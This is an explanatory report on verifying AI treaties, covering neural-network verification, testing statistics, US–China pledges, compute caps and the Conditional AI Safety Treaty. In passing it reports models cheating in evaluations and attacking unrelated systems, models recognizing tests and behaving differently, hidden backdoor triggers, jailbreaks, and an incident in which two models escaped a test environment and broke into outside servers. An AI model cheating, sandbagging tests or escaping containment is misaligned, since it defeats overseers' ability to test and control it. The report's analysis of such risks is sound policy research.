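*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 problems, which came from various research teams, including some of the competitors. The table lists some of the problems researchers attempt, though they may not be able to prove all of them.

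| Network | Number of weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys set rules over ranges of five measurements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays correct if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | Small changes in demand cause no serious violation of grid limits |
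| Larger image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the image |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The control tasks come closest to a "never" rule, because the property has to hold throughout the system's possible states, while most image problems concern small changes to one picture. But the control tasks involve only two to six measurements, and their networks are tiny.

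Ladner and colleagues also report how often a leading verifier succeeded on six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. One classifier labeled 83.5 percent of small color photographs correctly. For 66 percent of the photographs, the verifier proved that the label would stay correct if every color value changed by up to 2/255 of its range, and it ran out of time on 7 percent. A wider network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4 percent, but the verifier could prove this for only 60 percent of the photographs and ran out of time on 14 percent. For networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255, it succeeded on about 35 percent.

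Each photograph in this set contains 3,072 color values, so a single proof covers roughly 10²¹⁴⁷ altered versions of it, far more than anyone could test. But the proof applies only to that photograph, and a guarantee about small pixel changes is very different from a guarantee that an AI system will never cause a blackout.

Larger models are also harder to verify, partly because verifiers need so much memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two chips and completed a proof for an image classifier with about 3.8 million weights. A language model with 100 billion weights is about 26,000 times larger. The vision transformers in the competition share their basic design with language models, but their builders had to make them unusually small so that verifiers might be able to handle them.

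One set of problems does involve text, using classifiers with about 4,000 weights to recognize, for example, when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof begins with those numbers, so it does not cover the language model.

Progress may speed up as AI systems write better verifiers. Two researchers built vibecheck, the program that came second in 2026, by using Anthropic's Claude Code for two months. Such help makes verifiers easier to build, but large networks would still produce an enormous number of cases to check.

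### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that mathematical proofs are about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. NASA engineers used formal verification to check that bugs would not cause the software landing the Perseverance rover on Mars to fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only to about 40 percent.

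In reply, Ammann distinguishes an exact model from a sound one, which contains only true statements. The statement that a machine will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict its exact temperature. The five-second limit on the valves is the same kind of statement. A second safeguard would monitor for signs that the model is wrong and switch control to a simpler backup system.

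They also disagree about whether anyone could prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce a dangerous virus. Dickson argues that only a simulation of the human body could show how a new virus would affect it. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Ammann would ask only whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. A machine that refused every sequence that codes for such a protein would be safe, but it would also refuse some useful gene therapies.

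Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks such proofs would require a thousand years of progress in biology. One reader of Dickson's essay replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had asked for something more modest, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That goal is much more realistic, but the proof would miss any pathogen not on the list, just as the lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention at first left out the Novichok agents.

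Dickson also accuses the plan's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe answered that the plan requires only a bound on the risk, which can be above zero. This is a fair correction, but a bound still depends on the world model. Dickson seems right about viruses for now, and Ammann seems right about valves and perhaps parts of a power grid.

Dickson's most serious objection for a treaty is that a government might receive a flawless proof about a machine and have no way to know whether its inspectors are looking at that same machine. Hidden wiring or a manufacturing defect could make the two different. Dickson concludes that inspectors would need continuous access to the hardware, source code and designs, and doubts that AI companies would agree to that.

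Ammann suggests tying each proof to its machine with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. This is reasonable in principle, but it relies on much the same unfinished hardware as the schemes for monitoring chips. Zero-knowledge proofs could also keep the details private. A government would want this because an enemy could use an accurate model of its power grid to choose which parts to attack. But a rival that cannot see the model cannot tell whether the model leaves out an important cable.

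### Testing when no proof exists

For the systems that worry people most, inspectors would have to rely mainly on tests. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the arithmetic for checking log entries gives a 95 percent upper limit on p, the share of uses in which it breaks the rule:

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.03 percent. That could still mean up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. They would need three billion trials without a failure to have the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion.

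A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37 percent chance of completing the test without an intervention. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate after such a test is three per million miles.

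The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers search for unusual inputs that get past the safeguards. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, and users still found ways around its safeguards within a day. A more serious problem is that a hostile state could build in a secret trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a developer can hide one so well that finding it without the key is as hard as breaking a code.

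A model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. If it recognizes a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining ones provide any evidence, and the limit becomes

3 / [(1 − r)n]

If r is 90 percent, 10,000 clean trials would be consistent with up to three million failures in a billion uses, ten times as many as before. If the model recognizes every test, the trials provide no evidence about its behavior outside them. Inspectors would not know r, and it may rise as models improve.

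Current models misbehave often enough for testers to see it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. CyberScoop reports that some models searched the internet for solutions or attacked unrelated systems. When users challenged them, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. More capable models were no more likely to cheat. The researchers blamed training methods, so developers may be able to reduce the problem.

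A rule that AI agents must never cheat would therefore outlaw at least some of the models that AISI tested. An agreement could instead set a maximum rate, such as 1 percent on an agreed test. That would be more practical but could still require a lot of testing. If a model's true rate were 0.8 percent, for example, inspectors would need more than 5,000 independent runs to be reasonably sure that it was under the limit. A maximum of 1 percent might be tolerable for cheating on programming tasks, but it would be far too high for helping to black out a city.

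### Models that refuse to break treaties

Scher and Thiergart propose making AI systems part of enforcement. If AI does much of a country's intellectual work, governments could agree to design their systems to follow shared principles, such as refusing to help violate international agreements. If automation leaves a secret project with few potential whistleblowers, AI systems that refuse to work on it could partly make up for the lack of them.

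They think this is probably feasible for current systems, with substantial effort and a few years of research. For more advanced systems it may be extremely difficult, because it resembles the general problem of making AI do what people intend.

A rival would also need evidence that the refusals work, and most of it would have to come from tests. Inspectors could compare fingerprints of the weights to show that the deployed model was the one they had tested, but a government could still try to train the refusals out of a secret copy. Governments might also hesitate to rely on such a model in their armed forces, for fear that it would refuse a lawful order in a crisis.

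Even a model that reliably refused requests to break a treaty would have to recognize such requests. For example, an engineer could ask it to speed up communication between two groups of chips without mentioning that the chips were in an undeclared data center.

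## American and Chinese pledges on human control of weapons

Most of these schemes would need the agreement of the United States and China, which have not accepted any common limit on computation, network links or AI research. Their leaders have agreed that humans should stay in charge of certain military decisions. They have also set up talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

| Date | Subject | How the public learned of it | Announced means of checking |
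|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments' summaries of a meeting | None |
| September 2026 | Talks on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments' summaries of a state visit | None, and little to check |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' summaries of a state visit | None |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | An American official's television interview | None |

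### A sentence about nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. Both governments have therefore publicly endorsed this political statement, but it is not a treaty.

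The United States gave up almost nothing. The Biden administration had already prohibited using AI to bypass its launch procedures a month earlier, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. China conceded slightly more, since it had previously resisted making a public declaration, but neither government announced a change to any weapon or procedure.

They also did not define control. An officer who studies the evidence and then decides whether to launch has control by any definition. If the officer has four minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation, and no other information, it is much less clear who is deciding. Both arrangements arguably fit the sentence, and a rival could not tell them apart from outside. Unlike an open-air nuclear test, such a breach would leave no trace, because a missile flies the same way whether a general or a machine decided to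 launch it.

At the same meeting, Biden complained about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure in the United States, but the White House announced no promise on that subject. A promise to leave power grids alone would have been much harder to get, because it would have required China to stop something that American officials believed it was already doing.

### A dialogue and an incident channel

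The two governments went further when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, agreeing to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War's "red telephone." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. China's one-page statement also gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though the two sides agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

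A government that hid an accident would therefore break no published rule. The channel could still be useful. If an AI agent run by criminals in one country attacked a power grid in the other, the first country's government could use the channel to quickly deny responsibility and offer help. The second country's government would still have to decide whether to believe the denial, because the call itself would not be evidence that it was true.

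The plans for the talks are slightly more concrete. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, which is unusual for a security matter (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Officials who bargain over tariffs may be well placed to exchange a limit on AI for access to chips, but they are less likely to know how to inspect a data center.

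### Three versions of a military promise

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Bessent announced in a television interview that they had reached an understanding on military AI, and described it in three ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes all of them:

| Bessent's words | What they would cover |
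|---|---|
| Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Every decision, down to a single shot |
| No autonomy for "major military actions" | Large actions, from start to finish |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the start of a large operation |

SI is short for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's name for all AI. Under the narrowest version, a general could approve an operation in the morning and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets all day. The broadest version would require a human for each drone, but a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. If one operator supervises 100 drones and each needs permission to attack every ten minutes, the operator has 600 decisions to make in an hour, or six seconds for each, and probably controls very few of them.

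The Chinese accounts of the meeting do not mention weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi's view that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. The agency's longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence." Official summaries leave out a lot, so Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but neither account commits China to Bessent's wording. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

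The two governments use different names for the technology. After the September visit, the White House said both sides had agreed to call it super intelligence, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same talks as a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference is harmless in itself, but it shows how each side can describe a shared statement in its own terms when there is no common text.

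### Scientists' red lines and the UN talks

Some Chinese and Western scientists have written more exact rules. The International Dialogues on AI Safety is a series of meetings between leading researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At the meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines for AI systems:

| Subject | What no AI system should do, or be able to do |
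|---|---|
| Copying and self-improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help |
| Power | Unduly increase its own power and influence |
| Weapons | Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines |

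Most of these lines forbid abilities as well as acts, which makes them somewhat easier to check than the illustrative conduct clause. A tester can look for an ability before anyone has used it for harm. The line on deception is partly meant to protect those tests, since a model that can deceive its testers makes their other results unreliable. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" would still need to be defined with numbers or agreed examples.

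The line on cyberattacks also covers only models that can attack on their own. The hackers who targeted Siemens controllers in August 2026 used AI to write scripts and apparently ran the attacks themselves. The line would permit a model that wrote excellent scripts but could not manage a whole attack. None of the lines binds a government or forbids an army from using autonomous drones.

Diplomats have been discussing such drones at the United Nations for 13 years. On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to produce a text. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia also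 resisted binding rules.

The drafters will first have to settle what counts as human control. A Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks listed several features of an unacceptable weapon, including that no human takes part at any stage of its task and that nobody can stop it once it has started. A drone with an off switch would seem to fall outside that description, even if it chose all its targets itself. Both countries could therefore support a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" and still build nearly everything they have planned.

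### Why the promises came first

These commitments required little of either government, and each could decide for itself what they meant. A commitment that requires little isn't always defective, because the parties may already want to do what it says. Neither government wants a software error to start a nuclear war, so both would probably keep humans in charge of their nuclear weapons without any promise.

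Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control shows when a promise can last without inspectors. If the cost of cheating is small enough to ignore, their condition becomes

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG

S is again the value of avoiding an arms race or a war, G is the gain from successful cheating, λ is the chance that cheating succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it. If λ is 0.1 and nobody can detect cheating (τ = 0), the deal holds only while G is no larger than S. Raising τ to 0.9 lets the deal hold until G is about nine times S.

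For the nuclear promise, G is close to zero or even negative, because a machine that might launch missiles by mistake endangers its owner. Such a promise can last without inspection. G is much larger for drones, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and an army gains an advantage if its drones can attack without that link. G is also large for a limit on computation, at least if governments believe that the strongest models will decide wars or economic leadership. They would need good verification before they signed, and they do not yet have it.

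Promises of this kind may still lead to further agreements. Officials who have met several times know whom to call, and a public promise is slightly more embarrassing to break. However, the record so far gives little reason to expect a promise about nuclear launches to lead to limits on chips, and a government can repeat the promise every year without giving up anything new.

### An equal cap for unequal states

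A limit on computation would impose very different losses on the two sides. Suppose one state owns 900,000 AI chips and its rival owns 100,000, the nine-to-one ratio Parrack estimated for the United States and China. Each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and neither state wants a training run to last more than 100 days. Using all its chips, the first state could complete a run of about 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and its rival could complete one of about 3.5 × 10²⁶.

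| Cap on each run | Cut for the larger state | Cut for the smaller state | Ratio of largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 9 to 1 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 times smaller | None | 2.9 to 1 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 31 times smaller | 3.5 times smaller | 1 to 1 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3,100 times smaller | 350 times smaller | 1 to 1 |

The smaller state loses nothing under a cap of 10²⁷ and would presumably be glad to sign. Any cap low enough to constrain both states removes the larger one's advantage in the size of a single run. If methods improve threefold each year, a ninefold advantage in computation equals two years of progress in methods. The American lead has been shorter than two years.

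The larger state would keep some advantages. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, it could train about 113 models of the maximum size each year, while its rival could train 12. It could therefore run far more experiments, and it could use chips not needed for training to serve customers or run military software. A state that valued many good models more than one outstanding one might find the cap tolerable.

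Better algorithms change the result. Let m be the number of operations with ordinary methods that one operation with a state's own methods is worth. If C is the largest run the state could manage and B is the cap, its best model is worth

E = m × min(C, B)

With a cap that binds both states, the computation is equal and only m differs:

| Methods | Ratio of E with no cap | Ratio of E with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP |
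|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Larger state's are three times as efficient | 27 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Smaller state's are three times as efficient | 3 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

In the bottom row, an equal cap puts the leader behind its rival. A state with many chips would therefore want to know how good its rival's methods were before signing, but satellites can't show this. Even outsiders in the same country can be badly wrong, as Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs showed. A rival's eagerness to accept a low cap might be a sign that it had better algorithms, which would make a deal harder to reach.

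The level of the cap could also matter to the state with better methods. If many improvements work best in very large runs, as Davidson suggests, a low cap would reduce m as well as the computation, so this state would prefer a high cap or none.

Equal caps also give the side with more chips a better chance to break out. Suppose both sides respect a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP until one of them expels the inspectors and starts a run ten times as large. The state with 900,000 chips would finish in about a month, while the state with 100,000 would need more than nine months. China might reasonably ask for limits on the number of chips, particularly since the United States withdrew from the Iran deal. The United States would then have to dismantle or disable most of its data centers to obtain a cap that already favored China.

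### Chips, rare earths and reciprocity

The United States already limits how much computation China can use, without accepting any limit itself. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rule covers overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

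Bessent said in the interview that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a license. He said Chinese orders were sparse because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. He believed American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its leadership.

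An equal cap would replace a limit on China alone with one on both countries, a large concession for Washington if the chip controls work. Some evidence suggests they do. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas chips. If the controls slow China that much, American officials have little reason to trade them for a treaty, unless they fear their own companies' models more than China's.

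A cap that applied equally to both countries would be better for China than chip controls that apply only to China, and Beijing would probably ask for those controls to end in return for signing. But more chips would also let China break out of the agreement faster. In the example above, a state that went from 100,000 chips to 500,000 could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days instead of 289. American negotiators would need stronger verification to make up for this, including at Chinese chip factories.

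Chinese officials usually discuss limits on AI as a question of fairness. In Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment for AI development". In September, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin told a workshop for representatives of 37 countries that conflict and instability could follow if a few countries and companies monopolized AI resources (Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026)). The ministry also points to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China founded to make AI more accessible, especially to developing countries.

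Although speeches to developing countries are weak evidence of what China would accept in private, they suggest which terms it would find hard to defend in public. A treaty that cut nonmembers off from AI chips, as MIRI's draft would, looks much like the monopoly Liu described. Chinese diplomats could more easily defend an equal ceiling, since it would apply to the richest country as strictly as to any other.

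Both governments say they want reciprocity. Xi speaks of a relationship built on "respect, fairness and reciprocity," and Bessent of "balance and reciprocity." But reciprocity could mean either the same ceiling for both countries or the same percentage cut, and only the ceiling could take away the American advantage.

The United States and China do bargain over resources, but each bargains over the other's supplies. By the Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States had eased its controls on some AI chips and China had suspended export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) presented that summit as a step toward handling AI more pragmatically. Either side can reverse such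 exchanges within weeks, which makes them quick to arrange but a poor model for a limit meant to last decades. The September summit still left the competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

### What inspectors could check

Governments have chosen to make promises about weapons, which are among the hardest uses of AI to verify. Harack and colleagues compared several kinds of agreement and estimated which of them states could verify in 2025, and which after five years of serious work:

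| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies involving computation | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

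The favorable forecast for data centers rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss and that algorithms might improve rapidly. It still depends on governments paying for new verification hardware and for a data center that both sides trust.

Money would help less with weapons. Harack and colleagues find that detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive fields face severe political barriers as well as technical ones. A data center stays in one place, and its owner can keep it away from military secrets. To check whether a drone could attack without permission, an inspector would have to examine its software, sensors and radio, and could learn how to jam or deceive it. Checking a simpler rule, such as a limit on the number of drones, would reveal less, but it would not show whether a human made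 the decisions.

In November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published a paper on these difficulties. Shih and colleagues examine how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, which rely on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and caution that the methods vary in maturity. Officials and industry would still have to help find arrangements that both countries could accept.

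The nuclear statement is hard to translate into a claim that a rival could verify. "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" could mean that no launch order can reach a missile until two officers have each entered a code. Engineers might be able to prove this about a small piece of equipment, but a rival would also have to confirm that every route a launch order could take passes through that equipment. A map of those routes would help the rival disable the country's nuclear forces, so neither government is likely to share one. The claim also would not cover an AI system that misled the officers about an incoming attack.

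The new dialogue offers an easier place to start. If the two governments compare how they test models before release, they could turn that goal into a claim such as "this developer ran these tests on the model with this fingerprint before customers could use it." A dated log and a hash of the weights would support most of that claim. The governments would still have to agree on the tests and on which models must undergo them.

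## Computation thresholds that trigger tests of behavior

Governments could require tests of behavior for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Crossing that threshold would be legal, but the test results would determine whether the developer could continue work on the model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and used them to design such a treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

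### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The treaty would cover civilian and military models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if the United States and China both joined. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count the computation. The proposal gives no figure, but earlier proposals range from 10²¹ FLOP, in a treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. At the rate used for the computation clause, passing the lower threshold in 29 days would take one chip, and passing the higher one would take 10,000.

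Above the threshold, a developer would face audits of three things:

- **The model.** Public institutes would test it at intervals during development, with some access to its inner workings.
- **Security.** Auditors would check the protection against theft, since a thief could strip out the safeguards and run a model that nobody had tested.
- **Management.** Auditors would judge how the company handles risk, much as international inspectors read documents and interview staff at nuclear plants.

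Accredited private firms could do the last two. Unlike some earlier proposals, this treaty would not let a joint international laboratory build models that nobody else may build.

It is less clear who could halt development, and when. Scholefield and colleagues write in their summary that the institutes would have authority to pause a project, but their detailed provisions make governments responsible for enforcing the pause. They also want an institute to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet they require a pause only if an institute determines that it does. Many advanced models would probably fall between those two standards because the evidence would be inconclusive.

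Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomized trial of whether novices can make a bioweapon with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that a model is safe. They admit that the ideal way to do this, explaining how the model reaches its conclusions, is not yet possible.

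An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so rival countries would have to accept results from each other's institutes. Britain and the United States have tested models together, including OpenAI's o1, but Washington seems very unlikely to accept a Chinese institute's results for a Chinese military model.

### The thresholds in Europe and California

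Two laws already use computation thresholds as triggers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties above the threshold | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents |
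| Who tests the model | The developer and, if it chooses, the EU's AI Office | The developer or evaluators it hires |
| Strongest sanction | Removal from the market, or a fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |

The European version is closer to the treaty, because officials can test a model themselves. They have had little time to do so. The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not demand documents, evaluate models, order changes or impose fines until August 2, 2026, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The office started with an evaluation unit of 36 people, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Three weeks later it sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's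 first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

California relies more on disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 leaves it to companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, which public bodies can then check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues still want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

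An incident in July 2026 tested both laws. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the European law required a report of this incident but may not require reports of future ones. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

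California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the 10²⁶ computation threshold. That explanation is uncertain because McCandlish does not know how much computation OpenAI used, and SB 53 also requires reporting a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

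The break-in also suggests that tests themselves can be dangerous. Testing whether a model can attack a power grid involves giving the model tools and a reason to attack something. A treaty would need to set a structural limit on the test site, such as allowing no outside network connection.

### Following one model between two rivals

Suppose the United States and China agree on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and an American company trains a model that crosses it. The table shows how far each step has progressed. The time estimates are from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024).

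| Step | For a company and its own government | For a distrustful rival |
|---|---|---|
| Count the computation | Possible now, from company records | Medium feasibility, less than a year of work |
| Declare the model | Possible now | Possible now, but undeclared models remain |
| Agree on tests | Possible now, with immature tests | The same, and each side wants its tests kept secret |
| Test without revealing the weights | Organizations have demonstrated the method | Needs more secure chips or a neutral data center |
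| Confirm which model is in use | Only partly available | Medium feasibility, one to four years of work |

Parties can disagree even about how to count the computation. If the company spent 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining and 4 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold only if the treaty counts both. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, and the owner may leave the repeats out of the total. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that the owner declares as 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

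The company then declares the model and files a hash of its weights and code. Developers often change a model after outside testers have seen it, so the hash could soon be out of date. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-resistant record of versions, which could show that the model in use differs only slightly from the one tested. The treaty would have to define "slightly" carefully, since a little extra training can remove a model's refusals.

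Chinese inspectors would want to hide their questions so that the company could not train the model on the answers, and the company would want to hide the model's weights. Confidential computing could protect both secrets. *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration of this approach by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit. Each side could check every byte of the program, whereas neither could check a human inspector's memory so completely.

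A test of behavior also needs its own limit on resources, so the two sides must agree on how much computation the model may use while answering. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising this limit changes how capable an AI agent appears. If the treaty's limit is lower than what an attacker would use, a model could pass the test without revealing capabilities that the attacker could draw out.

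The test runs in a trusted execution environment, part of the hardware that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The chip hashes the program and weights and signs the result with a secret key. An inspector can then check which model produced the scores without seeing its weights. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites work that uses such hardware to prove safety scores, with much less overhead than zero-knowledge proofs.

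In 2024, Nvidia's confidential computing worked on only one H100 at a time. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, too little for the 200 GB model in earlier examples. Nvidia's newer chips also support confidential computing, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still finds that using it for governance on AI chips requires more research and development. Harack considers the technology good enough to start using with commercial models, but thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it to protect state secrets from a determined American or Chinese attack.

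The Conditional AI Safety Treaty calls for tests that go beyond asking a model questions. Good testers may want to examine a model's internals or train it a little further to bring out hidden abilities. The two governments would have to approve the code for each of these steps and decide what the testers could learn from it. Scher and Thiergart think it might be easier to send inspectors to a neutral data center. They also suggest that the two sides could jointly build an AI evaluator, if both could trust it.

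After a model passes its tests, the chips that serve customers would have to produce the same signed hash. Scher and Thiergart thought this problem was solved in principle, but companies have been slow to offer this proof. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the main services through which Google and Amazon sell access to AI models do not yet provide it.

Without the hash, inspectors could repeat their tests through the ordinary product and look for similar scores. But *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that tests of behavior cannot establish that a company is serving the expected version. The company could send the inspectors' questions to the approved model and everyone else's to another.

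A matching hash also does not show what runs on undeclared machines. Scher and Thiergart suggest having intelligence agencies look for economic or military results that the declared model could not have produced. They warn that AI research and cyber operations, such as attacks on a power grid, are important uses that would be hard to detect.

### Checking a safety case

Under the treaty, institutes could also require a safety case showing that risk is below a stated level. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. The UK institute and GovAI have published a sketch of a safety case arguing that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks.

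Once a model has the ability, its safety case has to rely on safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. An inspector would then have to know about every running copy of the model and confirm that each one has its filter. Suppose the filter stops a share c of dangerous answers, but a share u of the model's use takes place on copies without it. If dangerous requests are spread evenly, the share of dangerous answers that get through is

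(1 − u)(1 − c) + u

If every copy of a model has a filter that stops 99 percent of harmful requests, 1 percent get through. If 1 percent of use is on copies without the filter, almost 2 percent get through. The real share would be higher, because attackers would look for the unfiltered copies.

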